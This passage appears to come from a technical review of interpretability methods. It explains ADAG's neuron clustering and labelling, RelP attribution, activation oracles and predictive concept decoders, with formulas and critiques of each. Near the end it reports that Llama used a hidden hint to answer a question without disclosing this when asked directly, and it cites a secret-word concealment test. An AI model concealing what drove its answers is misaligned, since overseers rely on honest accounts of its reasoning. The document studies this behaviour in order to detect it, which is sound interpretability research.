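The most obvious drawback is limited coverage. To explain the output for a given class, NeurFlow selects only 16 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's last block. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 groups for a layer, while a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and public autoencoders have tens of thousands of features. They expect that using thousands of groups would take more engineering. Until then, a neuron may be missing from the groups because it has no important role, because its role is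 too specific for so few groups, or because the chosen text never required it.

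## Describing the neurons behind one answer: ADAG

ADAG, like NeurFlow, groups neurons before labelling them, but it works on a language model's answers. Given a set of similar questions, it traces the neurons that contributed most to the answers, then groups and labels them. People choose the questions and the number of groups, and the rest is automatic.

### Circuits made of neurons

ADAG traces circuits with the method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In that paper, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons had looked much larger than circuits of dictionary features largely because previous researchers had treated the numbers a feedforward layer adds to the residual stream as its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations, one step earlier, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron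 separately, which encourages the model to use single neurons for meaningful quantities.

To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. A second test removes the circuit and keeps everything else. If the circuit is complete, the same calculation should then give a value near 0, because no important neurons remain.

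A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. RelP leaves the model's output unchanged, but when working backwards from the output, it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. Where the model multiplies two values, RelP halves the gradient. For 3 × 4 = 12, value times gradient gives 12 for each factor, or 24 in total. Halving gives 6 each, which adds up to the correct 12. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. Its main simplification is to hold attention patterns fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens a head attends to.

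Even a small circuit can be hard to read. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons for the Dallas question that had especially meaningful labels in Choi and colleagues' catalogue, and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Scaling the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The independent labels were useful, but a person had to choose and interpret them, and the groups left out 91% of the circuit.

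### Attribution profiles

ADAG keeps a neuron if it accounts for more than 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits. For each question, it then calculates two lists:

input attribution of token i = (embedding of token i) · (gradient of the neuron's activation)

output contribution to logit j = activation × (gradient of logit j)

The input list has one number for each token in the question, and the output list has one for each of the five logits. Together, the two lists are the neuron's attribution profile.

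Most explainers instead receive the texts that activate a neuron most, sometimes with the tokens it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence has a locality bias, because it concentrates on the token where the neuron fires. For 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they traced activations back to the input on the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions much later in a text. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

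These results and ADAG's input profiles both leave out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to that token, possibly because attention heads use it as a default when no other token is useful. ADAG's input labels for neurons in those layers therefore describe only the smaller part of the attribution, which goes to other tokens.

### Measuring similarity

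ADAG compares two neurons' input lists using cosine similarity, and does the same for their output lists. It replaces any negative value with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × I × O / (I + O)

Here I is the input similarity and O is the output similarity. Their harmonic mean is high only if both are high, and zero if either is zero. The table shows three invented neurons, with two input tokens and two logits.

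| Neuron | Input "capital" | Input "Dallas" | Output "Austin" | Output "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −3 | −4 |

For A and B:

I = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

O = (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (1 × 5) = 0.6

similarity = 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 / 1.56 ≈ 0.74

A and C also have an input similarity of 0.96, but their output similarity is −0.6. ADAG replaces this negative value with zero, so their overall similarity is zero. With an ordinary mean, it would be 0.18, and they would still count as slightly alike. B and C have identical inputs and exactly opposite outputs, like the two cancelling neurons in the toy example, so their overall similarity is also zero.

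ADAG then averages the similarity over the questions for which both neurons are in the circuit. A pair that appears together on one question can therefore score as high as a pair that appears together on all 50. Two neurons that have a similarity of 0.8 on half the questions and oppose each other on the rest still average 0.4. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so a neuron that adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" can look identical to one that adds 0.03.

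### Forming the clusters

The next step, spectral clustering, treats the neurons as a network in which the similarities S are the strengths of the links. ADAG calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

In this formula, I is the identity matrix and D contains each neuron's total link strength. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give every neuron k coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons near each other. The standard k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into k clusters. Dividing by the totals in D, called normalisation, helps prevent one cluster from absorbing most of the network.

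Arora and colleagues compared several versions on their 50 questions about state capitals. The results below are for 64 clusters.

| Method | Pairs with opposite effects | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalised) | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, normalised | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 11.7% | 3.05 | 0.20 |
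| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, not normalised | 5.2% | 2.04 | 0.27 |
| k-means on the profiles themselves | 10.3% | 4.16 | 0.02 |

The first column of results gives the share of pairs of neurons within a cluster that have opposite effects on every logit. Variation in cluster size is the standard deviation divided by the average. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neurons resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other cluster.

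The harmonic mean alone does not keep opposing neurons apart. When Arora and colleagues left out the normalisation, 11.7% of pairs had opposite effects, probably because some clusters grew to include almost everything. The 0.0% also comes from a lenient measure, which doesn't count two neurons that disagree on four logits out of five. A silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so many neurons could plausibly belong to a neighbouring cluster.

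### Two long labels and a short one

ADAG averages the profiles in each cluster and writes separate labels for the inputs and the outputs. For the input label, an explainer fine-tuned by Choi and colleagues receives the questions with the influential tokens marked. For the output label, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives each question with its likely next tokens and the cluster's effect on each, on a scale from −10 to 10. ADAG writes several versions of each label and uses the explainer-simulator method to choose between them. One simulator predicts the input attributions from the input label, and another predicts the output contributions from the output label. ADAG keeps the version of each label whose predictions correlate best with the actual values. A label can therefore score well for describing effects, which isn't possible with detection scoring.

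Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the long labels for all the clusters together and writes a label of one to three words for each. It is told to make the labels distinctive, although similar clusters may have similar ones. If a cluster suppresses something, it wraps the label in "not[...]". ADAG labels jointly across clusters as well as within them, because the wording of each short label depends on the other clusters.

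Labelling all the clusters at once should reduce label collision but doesn't eliminate it. Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on two-digit addition, with 256 clusters, and four of the clusters involved in 18 + 24 have the same label, "not[correct sums]".

A distinctive label can also hide a cluster's general role. When Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, one cluster got the label "Sacramento S-capitals". They describe it as a broad cluster for capitals, and removing it on the Dallas question reduced the probability of "Austin" from almost 100% to 1.0%. A reader who saw only the label would probably expect the cluster to be irrelevant to Austin.

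ADAG doesn't score the short labels, and they don't seem to be stable. Two lists in the appendices give different short labels for what appear to be the same clusters in Llama. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other, while "not[geography answers]" is cluster 55 in one and cluster 16 in the other. The long labels can be noisy too. The input label for the "Dallas Texas" cluster includes "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" as well as Dallas.

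Other methods for labelling circuits label the features first and use the labels to group them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names a semantic feature after the token on which it activates most strongly, such as "Texas", and then merges features that have the same name and the same type of role. Shared labels are useful here because they define the groups, but a wrong name puts a feature in the wrong group. Patel and colleagues tell the model that groups their labelled features never to form a group for a grammatical pattern. This makes a graph of facts easier to read, but it would leave features for plural nouns ungrouped even if they determined the answer. ADAG has no such rule, and its clusters don't depend on the wording of any label.

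### Labels compared with a human expert's

To test the labels separately from the clustering, Arora and colleagues used eight groups of neurons that people had assembled for the Dallas question. A human expert and the explainers labelled the groups from the same evidence, and the simulators scored both sets of labels.

| Group | Input label, human | Input label, model | Output label, human | Output label, model |
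|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The models matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs. But they had an advantage, because their figures are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score used for the comparison. Going from five attempts to 20 substantially raised the scores for input labels. The simulators also made predictions for the same questions the explainers had seen, so the scores don't measure whether a label holds for new questions. With only eight groups and one expert, the 0.005 difference on inputs means very little, but the 0.164 difference on outputs is large enough to be interesting.

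### Removing the clusters

The best evidence that ADAG's clusters matter comes from setting their neurons to zero. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster this way cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This fits the label, since the model seems to lose information about which state the question concerns but still answer the question. Removing the "capital city first token" cluster made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%.

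Some of these effects carry over to other questions. When the correct answer was Sacramento, removing "capital city first token" made "California" the top answer. On a question about Georgia, the model already preferred "Georgia" to "Atlanta", and removing the "Georgia Savannah" cluster reduced "Atlanta" to 5.5%, compared with about a third after most other removals. In a separate study of harmful medical advice, Arora and colleagues found that changing the activations of a few clusters strongly affected how often Llama gave such advice.

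Most clusters do little by themselves. ADAG found 25 clusters for the Dallas question, and 22 of them each changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 percentage points when removed alone. For 18 + 24, Arora and colleagues tried both zeroing and doubling the neurons in each of the 57 clusters, and the top answer was always 42. Removing the cluster labelled "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%, and doubling it lowered the probability to 89.1%, although a reader of the label would expect removal to lower the probability and doubling to raise it.

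Redundancy may explain some of these small effects. Arora and colleagues connect the addition results to earlier evidence that this model adds numbers using many separate rules of thumb, so losing one might have little effect. Removing several clusters together would test this explanation. ADAG's profiles may also overstate some effects. RelP's linear approximation holds only for the model's actual activations, and setting neurons to zero moves the model away from them.

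### Where ADAG's labels apply

Arora and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for the capitals, 20 for the medical questions and 256 for addition. Fewer clusters would presumably merge "Dallas Texas" with other places, and more would split it. The silhouette scores give some guidance, but they are too low to identify a natural number of clusters.

The labels also apply only to the questions that ADAG received. Many labels for the capitals clusters name a single state or city, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids". There were only 50 questions about state capitals, so the evidence for each of these labels may come from one or two questions. Neurons in the Iowa cluster could respond to something unrelated in a news article or a computer program, as polysemantic neurons often do. A new set of questions needs new profiles, clusters and labels. Arora and colleagues did make the tracing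 fast enough for larger sets. They traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors.

*ADAG* does not compare the cluster labels with independent labels of the same neurons, even in its appendices. The comparison with the human expert varies who writes the labels, and the clustering comparison varies how neurons are grouped. It is therefore unclear how much of ADAG's success comes from labelling groups and how much from using attribution as evidence. One could separate the two by using each neuron's own attribution profile to label it independently, then comparing how well a judge predicts the results of ablations from those labels and from the cluster labels.

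### Models that read whole activations

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about a model's activations, without labelling individual units at all. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to do this. They took activations from the original model and inserted them into a prompt that also contained a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder token, they changed the copy's own activation h to

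h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The inserted activation is v, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, the formula adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of v, so that inserted activations of different sizes have similar influence.

The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations. The trained models, called activation oracles, could answer kinds of questions they had not seen in training. In one test, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tests of this sort.

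An oracle can get the right answer without learning anything about how the model works, because activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the text that produced them, and the oracle could answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes testing this by training one model to reconstruct the text from the activations and having a language model answer from the reconstruction. If those answers are as good as the oracle's, the oracle may be conveying nothing beyond the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on facts about invented people that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that never appeared in the prompt. The oracles for open models recovered about 14% of these facts, compared with 5% without oracle training, so they evidently read some information that was not in the text, but not much.

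Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when confidence is low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and gave the oracle activations from several layers. This raised the score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but they call the capability gains marginal and report that hallucinations are still frequent. Repeating a question helps filter out guesses. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers had to agree, only 19.4% of cases remained, but 94.3% of those were right.

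If ADAG labels a cluster "Dallas Texas", a researcher can set those neurons to zero and see whether the answer changes. An oracle might answer that the model is thinking about Texas, but it doesn't produce a catalogue of labelled neurons. The researcher therefore has no particular neurons to remove, can't look up where else they are active, and can't correct a label for the next person to use. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that using oracles means losing knowledge of mechanisms, targeted experiments and understanding that builds up over time. However, researchers who use oracles don't have to choose units, clusters or the order in which to label them.

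Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to keep a catalogue. Their system has an encoder that turns the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that answers questions using only that list:

a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b)

The encoder uses W₁ and b to score 32,768 concepts for each token, keeps the 16 highest scores with TopK, and uses W₂ to turn them into a vector for the decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together by giving the encoder activations from 16 tokens of a web page and having the decoder predict the next 16 tokens. They then fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users, and labelled every concept independently with Choi and colleagues'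 pipeline.

The decoder often revealed information that Llama didn't report when asked directly, such as that it had used a hidden hint to answer a question. But passing activations through 16 concepts can lose information. On one difficult task, removing this restriction more than tripled the decoder's performance, even though it had never been trained on unrestricted activations. The concepts also became little easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 50 active features overtook them in interpretability.

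Labelled concepts can be used to check the decoder's answers, but the check is less reliable when a label is imprecise. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept with "legal or formal contexts" in its label was among the most active. Huang and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence, but the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might have been active for a reason unrelated to the law.

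A second example is more convincing. Llama sometimes answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what else Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Transluce had already used its catalogue of labelled neurons to find those related to dates, and had corrected the errors by suppressing them.
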